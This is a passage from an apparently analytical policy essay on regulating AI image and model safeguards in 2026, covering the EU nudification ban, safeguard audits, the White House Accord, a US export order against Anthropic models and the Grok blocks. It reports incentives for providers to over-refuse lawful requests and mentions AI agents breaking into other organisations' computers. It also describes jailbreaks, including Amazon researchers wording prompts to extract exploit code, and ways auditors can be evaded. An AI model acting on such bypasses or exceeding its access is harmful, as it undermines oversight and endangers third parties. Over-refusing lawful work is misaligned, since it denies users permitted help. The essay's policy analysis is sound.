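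Early evidence suggests that compliance is poor. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) summarises an audit, reported by WIRED, in which Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries. When they uploaded a photorealistic image of a woman to each site, eight of the ten removed items of clothing, and six undressed her completely without payment. The only protection they found was a box that users tick to confirm they have consent. Shultz called the ban "a recommendation, rather than a prohibition".

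A user ticking a box does not prove that the person in the picture consented, so these sites would fail even if they claimed to serve only consenting adults. The woman in the test image was AI-generated, so no real person was undressed, and the outputs were probably not forbidden images because they depicted nobody identifiable. But a site that undresses a photorealistic AI-generated woman on request would almost certainly do the same to a real person.

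The audit took place too soon after the start date to show whether enforcement will work. It also covers only sites built to digitally undress people, which regulators can condemn without deciding what counts as an adequate safeguard. It won't be clear whether the standard can separate general-purpose generators with adequate safeguards from those without them until an authority has to judge a product like Paintbox.

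### A standard in words or a number

Lawyers distinguish between rules, which fix the content of a duty in advance, and standards, which leave much of it to whoever applies the law later. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, and a duty to drive carefully is a standard. The requirement that safeguards be "reasonable and adequate" is a standard. China's 95% refusal threshold resembles a rule, although it appears in a recommended document.

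In 1992, the American law professor Louis Kaplow gave the classic economic account of the choice between rules and standards. Rules take more effort to write, because someone has to work out the answer beforehand, but less effort to follow and apply, because people don't have to work it out each time. A rule is therefore worth the extra effort when many people often face the same question, and a standard is better when cases are rare or vary widely.

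The EU's ban has features of both situations. Many companies sell image generators, and all of them need to know how often a filter may fail. With a standard, each has to pay lawyers and testers to guess, and authorities in 27 countries may reach different conclusions. But the products range from catalogue tools to chatbots, and both attacks and filters change quickly.

The uncertainty also gives companies a reason to block too much. A provider that lets forbidden images through risks a heavy fine, while Article 5 imposes no penalty for refusing a lawful request. Recital 12 keeps certain uses lawful but does not oblige anyone to offer them. A cautious company may refuse to produce any image that shows much skin, including lawful ones for swimwear shops, doctors and painters.

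Another worry is that no provider can rule out every way around its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they had examined, which supports this concern. Koever reports that groups such as AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of automated systems, warned against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others. The groups argued that such liability would paralyse research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it.

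The final text partly addresses this by requiring reasonable rather than perfect measures, and by treating anyone who deliberately removes an open model's safeguards as responsible for the result. But "reliably prevent" is still a demanding standard, and a provider whose product has just failed in public may struggle to convince an authority that it could not reasonably have prevented the failure.

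Defenders of the wording can reply that a fixed number would soon be out of date. If the law had required a 5% failure rate and better filters later made 0.1% easy to achieve, companies could lawfully stop at 5%. A standard tied to the state of the art tightens as the best products improve. A fixed number also encourages companies to focus on passing the test rather than preventing harm, as the Chinese question banks do.

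This argument is strong against writing a percentage into the statute, because changing it would require new negotiations between the Parliament and member states. It is weaker against putting a number in guidelines, which the Commission can revise without a new law. The Commission could, for example, specify a test with secret prompts, a stated number of attempts and a maximum failure rate, and presume that providers that pass are compliant until evidence of real misuse appears. The guidelines could also cap refusals of lawful requests. Companies would get the certainty they now lack, and the article would still prohibit a product that passed the test but failed in practice.

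### Minnesota's law and the free-speech objection

Minnesota's HF 1606 allows penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. The version that legislators debated in 2025 counted each unlawful access, download or use of a service that undresses people as a separate violation. Under that wording, a provider would be liable if its service let someone create such an image, whether or not its safeguards were adequate. Better filters would only reduce the number of violations. If the improved Paintbox let 50 forbidden images through in a month and each counted as a violation, its provider could owe up to $25 million. Under the EU rule, the same provider would owe nothing if an authority accepted its safeguards as adequate.

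xAI challenged the Minnesota law under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech from American governments. The company makes Grok, the chatbot that users had employed earlier in 2026 to generate thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times. A challenge of this kind matters for conditional permissions in general, because many of the capabilities that legislators want to control consist of producing words or pictures.

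The objection fails if an AI system's output is not speech, a question American courts have not settled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, that a chatbot's output was speech. But the First Amendment protects pictures in general, and people who use a generator to make satire or art are expressing themselves whether or not the company is.

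If the output is speech, a law that applies because of what an image depicts usually has to pass strict scrutiny. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. A state can make a good case that preventing sexual deepfakes is a compelling interest. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a law against sharing private sexual images without consent, and upheld it.

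The dispute is more likely to be about whether such a law is necessary. The law in *Casillas* punished people who shared images, whereas a law against nudification tools also applies to companies and to images that nobody shares. A challenger can argue that the state should instead punish the people who make or publish the fakes. Congress took a similar approach in 2025 by making it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent and requiring platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours.

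European supporters of the ban answer that acting only after the harm is inadequate. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, quotes Michael McNamara, who co-led the Parliament's work on the amendment, as saying that victims had too long been left to seek a remedy after finding an image, and that the ban would stop the abuse "at source". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that removing content after the harm is "not nearly enough". The argument is persuasive where copies spread faster than anyone can delete them, though a court could accept it and still find a particular law too broad.

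The EU's lawmakers faced the same objection under rules that give legislators more room to restrict speech. Recital 14 describes the bans as justified interferences with freedom of expression, and European courts generally ask whether such an interference is proportionate. The difference from US law is clearest for wholly synthetic child abuse material, which the EU ban covers. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-made sexual images that seemed to show children but involved no real child. American legislators can still forbid such images if they are obscene.

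A true licence would also face a problem in American courts, which are especially hostile to laws that require official approval before anyone may speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a system that required a state board to approve films before cinemas could show them. It held that the censor must bear the burden of proving that a film is unprotected, and that a court must be able to review the decision promptly. Conditional permission usually puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that the safeguards work.

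A regulator could answer that it is testing a machine, not reviewing individual pictures. That answer has some force because an approved generator could make millions of images without further permission, but it would be weaker if the test depended on which subjects the generator refused to depict. In China's filing process, officials check before launch whether a chatbot's political answers are acceptable. *Freedman* would make such a system very hard to defend in the United States. Neither the EU ban nor a law like Minnesota's requires advance approval, so both avoid the most serious form of this objection.

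Penalties after the event can still suppress lawful speech. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. Booksellers would have protected themselves by selling only books they had inspected, and the public would have lost access to many lawful books. An image company that faces a $500,000 penalty for each failure has a similar reason to refuse lawful requests.

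Giving companies credit for good safeguards would weaken that objection, since those that had taken reasonable care would have less to fear from an occasional failure. But a defence worded as loosely as the EU's would be open to a different challenge in American courts, which also strike down laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid. A published failure rate, with a stated test for measuring it, would help to answer both objections.

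## Who tests the safeguards and who checks the testers

A published failure rate is only as reliable as the people who measure it. Developers know their own systems best, but a company that would lose a market by failing a test has a strong reason to pass it. A regulator can choose among four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Access | Who pays | What the tester may publish | Who can overrule the tester |
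|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests itself | Everything | The developer | What management approves, within the law on false statements | Management, and sometimes a regulator afterwards |
| The developer hires a private auditor | What the contract allows | The developer | What the contract allows | The developer, by narrowing the work or hiring someone else next time |
| A third party assigns the auditor | What the scheme's rules require | A common fund, which developers can pay into | A standard report to the regulator, perhaps with a public summary | The body that runs the scheme |
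| A government laboratory tests | What developers offer or the law compels | Taxpayers | What security rules and agreements with developers allow | Ministers or senior officials |

No third party seems to assign the auditors in AI, so that row describes how such a scheme would work.

A developer's own staff can switch off filters, read every log and repeat a test the same day. But their managers decide what to do with bad results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about self-certification, because commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

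Hiring an auditor does not remove that pressure, since the developer still controls the contract. Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside testing of AI models as of December 2025 and found that most testers had only the access ordinary users have. Testers with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Some developers' safety reports mentioned outside testers without naming them.

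Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how such an audit can mislead. An audit firm agrees to examine only a few controls and writes a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. If the firm also helped design those controls, it is judging its own work. The problem is real, although Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who may perform them.

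A government laboratory doesn't need developers' fees, but it may face political pressure, for instance to help domestic companies stay ahead of foreign ones. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that most governments can hire enough experts or keep up with new models. They prefer private auditors working under public rules, partly so that no single institution controls all oversight. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI, such as METR and UL Solutions, so they too have an interest in a larger private market.

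### What an auditor needs in order to check a safeguard

An auditor has to know that the version it tests is the one customers use. After the audit, a developer might relax a filter, replace a classifier or send some users to a different model, without meaning to deceive anyone.

An auditor can check whether the public version matches the audited one by opening ordinary customer accounts without telling the developer and running the same attacks on both. Suppose that five of 500 attacks succeed against the audited version and 15 succeed against the public one. If the two versions were equally strong, a gap that large would appear by chance about once in 25 comparisons, so the auditor would have good reason to ask what had changed.

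The auditor also needs to test the whole product to measure how often harmful requests succeed. They then need to repeat the test with the filters switched off, to see what the model would do if the filters failed and therefore how much the product's safety depends on them.

Auditors can use logs to see how the safeguards perform outside the test, including how quickly the developer fixed failures and whether staff ignored warnings. But the logs also contain customers' private conversations and details that would help an attacker. Auditors can work on the developer's premises, or in a secure computing environment that lets them analyse data without copying it. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried such an environment with Anthropic and UK AISI, though only on small systems that customers did not use.

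The secure environment also has to protect the auditor by preventing the developer from watching the tests and training its safeguards on the attacks used in them.

The auditor also needs the right to repeat its tests when the system changes. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that automatically become void when the conditions they list, such as the filter settings, change materially. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

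### Levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. They also give cost estimates, which they call highly uncertain.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Main sources of evidence | What the auditor could still miss |
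|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests with filters on and off, selected documents, company statements | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Deeper model access, staff interviews, repeats of some of the company's tests | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud |
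| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to every model, continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception or collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Its examples of the first AAL-1 audits include one in which METR, a non-profit AI evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. In January 2026, AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

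AAL-1 is too weak for a conditional permission because the auditor doesn't verify that the tested system matches the deployed one. That verification starts at AAL-2, where the auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it. This assumption may be reasonable for a voluntary audit, but it is riskier when the result decides whether a company can sell its main product.

AI companies also release models too often for auditors to start a months-long audit afresh for each one. On 22 September 2026 alone, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Auditors would have to examine slow-changing matters, such as how a company decides on releases, once or twice a year and test the new safeguards at each release.

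### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to have private auditors measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They worked with the regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of similar size. In the control group, plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. The researchers made four changes for the treatment group:

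- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other engineers to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, they paid auditors partly according to how accurate their reports were.

They also took independent measurements at plants in both groups to see how much the auditors misreported. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit.

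Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked in both groups, and they too reported more honestly at plants in the treatment group, which suggests that incentives mattered more than character or skill.

Plants in the treatment group also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose if the regulator learned their true emissions.

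Every plant in the treatment group received the full set of changes, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. It does show that auditors may misreport even a simple physical measurement when the company they are measuring can replace them.

### What carries over to AI

AI auditors paid by the developers they audit face the same conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the developer to pay only at AAL-3 and above, although they want urgent research into other ways of paying. The Gujarat results are a reason to start below that level. A levy on developers could fund the audits without letting any developer choose its own auditor.

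A regulator could also look for false results by checking whether reported scores cluster just on the passing side of a limit. Chinese officials, for example, could compare the refusal scores that companies report when they file. A cluster just above the 95% pass mark would be suspicious, but it would not prove cheating, since companies may keep improving their models until they pass.

Back-checks are harder to apply to red teams. Two engineers who measure the same chimney on the same day should get similar results, but two honest red teams testing the same safeguards may not. Suppose each team independently has a 60% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in its allotted time. In 48% of cases, only one team will find one, so disagreement alone is weak evidence of dishonesty.

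A regulator could instead recheck the repeatable parts of an audit. The auditor would record every attack, and the developer would preserve the version the auditor tested. A second team could then rerun a random fifth of the attacks. If the auditor had falsified ten results, the rerun would have an 89% chance of including at least one of them. This would catch invented or altered results, but not an auditor that deliberately avoided promising attacks. To test for that, the regulator could have the developer plant a known weakness in a test copy and see whether the auditor finds it.

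Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, so an auditor who lost one client could find others. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and one of them could provide much of an auditor's income. Random assignment achieves little if only two or three auditing firms are qualified. Because those firms would work for direct competitors, they would need strict rules against passing on trade secrets.

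Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour partly because the regulator could punish violations. An AI audit with no consequences would have a much weaker effect.

### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each will hire an outside auditor to judge whether its internal controls work, the same arrangement Gujarat's plants had before the experiment. A committee of each company's board will review the findings. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the text leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the administration announced no means of enforcing it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding'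 safety commitments* (Duball).

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026, each must form an internal safety team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

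An auditor may start work a month before the company has any standards to audit against, and the company will write those standards itself. As Desai points out, the Accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by hiring an experienced red team for six months or by paying for a short review of documents.

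The audits may also leave out many of the safeguards that a conditional permission depends on. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The White House was responding to AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computers. An auditor who checked only for such access would learn little about whether a user could persuade a model to help with a biological weapon.

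Still, the Accord gives all six companies a reason to let outsiders in, which could give more auditors experience. Congress could later add the missing rules on independence, access and publication.

### The unpublished American tests

The US government also has its own tests. Under an executive order from June 2026, officials ask developers to let them see powerful new models ahead of release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework for evaluating these models. It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework, according to Wang's (2026) *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

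*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the voluntary US framework as a way to test models' hacking capabilities. The public does not know whether the framework also measures how well safeguards restrain those capabilities. If it doesn't, a model with excellent filters could get the same result as one with none.

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows that the government released 132 pages in September with nearly everything of substance blacked out. The two sides then reached an agreement over the records. But in November the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

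Companies have reason to treat the voluntary tests as compulsory, because they cannot know how the government will respond if they refuse. In June, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

### British access to American models

UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model, but leading developers have voluntarily let it test their models before release. That access became uncertain in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model.

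An American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. The concern is reasonable if a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software. But waiting also meant that one government could deprive another of evidence about products the other country's citizens might use.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed the report, but said that representatives of Trump and the two companies had not immediately responded to requests for comment. Even if access is back to normal, the episode shows that conditional permission would be fragile if it relied on voluntary tests. A law could avoid this by barring developers from offering a model in the country unless they gave the testers access to it.

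### The EU's power to demand access

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance with the law, or when the office needs to investigate a serious, large-scale risk. It can demand access through a software interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on developers that refuse access.

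This gives the EU much stronger access than Britain has. But the Act does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release, so the Office may test it only after the public has started using it. Washington could also tell an American company to withhold a model that Brussels had ordered it to provide.

### Too few qualified testers

Legal access is of little use without testers who can break a safeguard. A good tester of biological safeguards needs to understand both biology and jailbreaks, and many of the people who do already work for AI developers. Rules that make experts wait before moving between a developer and an auditor protect independence, but they also reduce the supply of testers. The EU's code of practice generally requires signatories to use independent outside evaluators, but a signatory may go without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified.

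A regulator could relieve the shortage by dividing the work. The developer would run the large routine tests, an assigned auditor would repeat a sample of them and search for new attacks, and a government laboratory would check the auditor and handle the most sensitive subjects. Mixed teams would also help, because a firm that knows how to examine records and controls can hire specialists to attack the model.

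Someone must also be able to disqualify a bad auditor. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit supervisor modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The supervisor could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the supervisor's standards. Without such a body, a lenient auditor might attract more clients than a strict one.

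### Secret tests and the right to challenge them

Governments have good reasons to keep some of a test secret. A list of hacking tasks could reveal which computer systems officials think are vulnerable. Criminals could use detailed results to choose a model and get past its filters. Developers could also train their models on published questions, as they can with China's question banks.

These reasons justify hiding the attacks and some results, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding the rules: which models the government tests, what standard they have to meet, who decides and how a developer can object. If the rules are secret, a company can't show that officials applied the standard wrongly, and the public can't tell whether the government held back a model because it was dangerous or because its maker had fallen out of favour.

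Secrecy can also favour large companies. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that the big developers had seen the American rules while open-source developers were largely left out. Companies that know the rules can prepare months in advance. A coalition from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

If a government considers even the standard sensitive, because it shows which capabilities officials fear most, a judge or an inspector with security clearance could hear a developer's objections in private. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for audits, with full reports for boards and some regulators, redacted ones for everyone else, and independent mediation when a developer disputes a request for access. The government could also publish old test questions after replacing them, so that outside experts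 could judge whether the tests were good.

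## How permission is withdrawn and restored

Safeguards that pass a fair test can still fail after release, so a conditional permission needs a rule for handling failures. The rule must specify what counts as a failure, how long the developer has to fix it, whether people may use the product in the meantime, and what evidence is required to restore full access.

UK AISI's test results suggest that no leading model could stay on the market if any jailbreak counted as a failure. A regulator that counted only proven harm would act too late for the gravest risks, but evidence of harm can still support withdrawing permission. American drug regulators, for example, sought the withdrawal of an opioid after seeing how people abused it.

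A regulator can derive the repair deadline from the failure rate it permits. With a limit of one failure in 1,000 attempts, a published jailbreak that always works uses up the year's allowance in about nine hours. If the jailbreak lets through only a share u of harmful attempts, the allowance lasts:

365 × 0.001 ÷ u days

The developer has less than four days to repair a jailbreak that works on a tenth of attempts, and about five weeks to repair one that works on a hundredth. If the repair takes longer, the developer has to restrict use until it is finished. The formula behind these limits is strict because it assumes every attacker learns of the jailbreak at once.

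### The order of 12 June

The United States had no published rule of this kind in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work, and released Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the public. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

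On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on the morning of 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. But a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

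A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026). The letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but did not explain why the restrictions had become necessary.

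The order didn't cover American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of the bypass. Amazon's researchers worded their prompts so that Fable 5 identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

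The government's version was much graver. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the response seemed far out of proportion to it. She said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders ask.

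Anthropic showed Moussouris the report and had a great deal of money at stake. But its central claim is easy to check, because anyone with the report could try the same prompts on the other models. The government has offered no comparable public evidence for the more serious version.

### What reopened access

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he attached a list of approved organisations, which he could change at any time. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access to Mythos 5, but the controls on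 Fable 5 remained.

A letter of 30 June withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the Amazon report. When it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says that the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the same safeguards that the government had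 found too weak on 12 June.

Anthropic also made promises. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick listed three: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list is more specific. When a model advances capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards. It will also tell them about significant jailbreaks, share the fixes for independent testing, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard.

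Neither the public parts of the letters nor Anthropic's account contains a measurable criterion for reopening access. The 99% figure comes closest, but it applies to a single technique, and Anthropic presented it as a test result, not as a level the government had required. If each attempt with that technique had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

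The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the specific terms of Anthropic's commitments remain undisclosed. Other developers therefore can't tell what they would have to prove after a similar order. The firm also notes that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the licence if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". The second condition means Anthropic could lose permission even if it keeps every commitment, and it may not know what would trigger that.

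### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The article describes the request as the first of its kind before a launch. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate.

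OpenAI complied, and on 26 June it gave a small group of partners access and told the government who they were. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it objected to making such a process permanent because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. OpenAI also used the preview to find out how often its safeguards interrupted legitimate work, which developers rarely get to test with real customers before a general launch.

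CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

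The delay lasted 13 days, nearly as long as the Fable 5 shutdown, but it did less damage because nobody had yet built their work around GPT-5.6.

### Security, licensing or politics

These events can be read as a security response that worked. Officials learned of a jailbreak, stopped foreign access within a day, and restored it after the developer had strengthened its safeguards and agreed to closer testing. They may also have had classified reasons to worry about who was using the models. But the danger may have been small. If Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit code, blocking it on Fable 5 did little to protect anyone. The promise of early access to future models and their safeguards is probably more valuable than the classifier.

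In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government is running a licensing system without published rules. The executive order of 2 June expressly ruled out any mandatory licence for new models. Ten days later the government forced two models off the market, so OpenAI had reason to treat the government's next request as an instruction. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily, but he objects to the secrecy. With no rules on who counts as a trusted partner, he writes, an administration could give one political party early access to the best models before an election and deny it to the other.

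In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the public still could not tell which models the government's testing framework covered.

Others suspect political pressure. Anthropic had been fighting the Defense Department since February, when the department labelled it a "supply-chain risk". Bove traces that dispute to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* notes that the government never made clear why it had singled out Anthropic's models.

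Two facts suggest that politics was not the whole explanation. The government also made a request of OpenAI, which had no such quarrel, and it lifted the controls quickly. But Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties rather than a request. The difference could reflect hostility, or it could be because GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale.

Conner's reading has the best support because it depends on what officials did, not why. They decided who could use the models, and both companies treated those decisions as binding. A White House official's insistence that no permission exists doesn't change that. The evidence can't settle why officials acted. If the government had published its criteria beforehand, outsiders could have checked the order against those criteria.

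### Whether access to a model is an export

The June order also depended on a disputed reading of export law. The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, usually in confidence, that it now needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security, the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. The June letter was the first to cover every foreign national.

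Export rules cover technology as well as goods. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). But the weights of Fable 5 never left Anthropic's servers. A user in Toronto typed a question and received an answer. The order is valid only if that exchange counts as releasing the model or the answer itself counts as controlled technology.

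Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the Commerce Department's position novel. The department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, and companies still rely on them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not adequately cover it.

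The department's best reply is that users may be able to extract the technology through distillation, which would make access resemble release. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak because the rules already reject a similar one about ordinary software. Engineers can slowly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet giving that version to a foreigner is not a deemed export.

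Rozenshtein considers the government's authority at least plausible. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Some of a model's answers might fit that definition if they helped someone build hacking tools, which would justify controlling those answers. To ban all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block them, so this legal argument depends on how well the safeguards worked.

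On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on the order. Congress has also made export-control decisions harder to challenge by exempting them from most of the general law under which courts review government agencies.

### The blocks on Grok

In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines withdrew and then restored access to xAI's chatbot Grok, after users made sexual images of real people with it. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia did so the next day, and the Philippines followed within the week.

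The steps were clearest in Malaysia. The country's communications regulator sent notices to xAI and the social network X on 3 and 8 January, and found that their replies relied mainly on users to report abuse. It then blocked Grok until the companies had effective safeguards. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after 12 days, when the regulator said it had confirmed the additional safety measures.

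The Philippines announced after about a week that it would restore access to Grok, because xAI had promised to remove the image-manipulation features that had caused concern. Indonesia kept its block until 1 February, then lifted it conditionally, based on a letter from X describing the steps the company had taken. Officials said they would keep checking those claims and could block Grok again if they found further violations.

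None of the three governments set a failure rate that Grok had to meet, and two of them restored access on the basis of a company's written promises, which was probably too little. Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested Grok in late January with pictures of themselves and colleagues, and it still produced sexualised images for most of their requests. The results may not apply to the version in South-East Asia, but a regulator could have run the same test in an afternoon.

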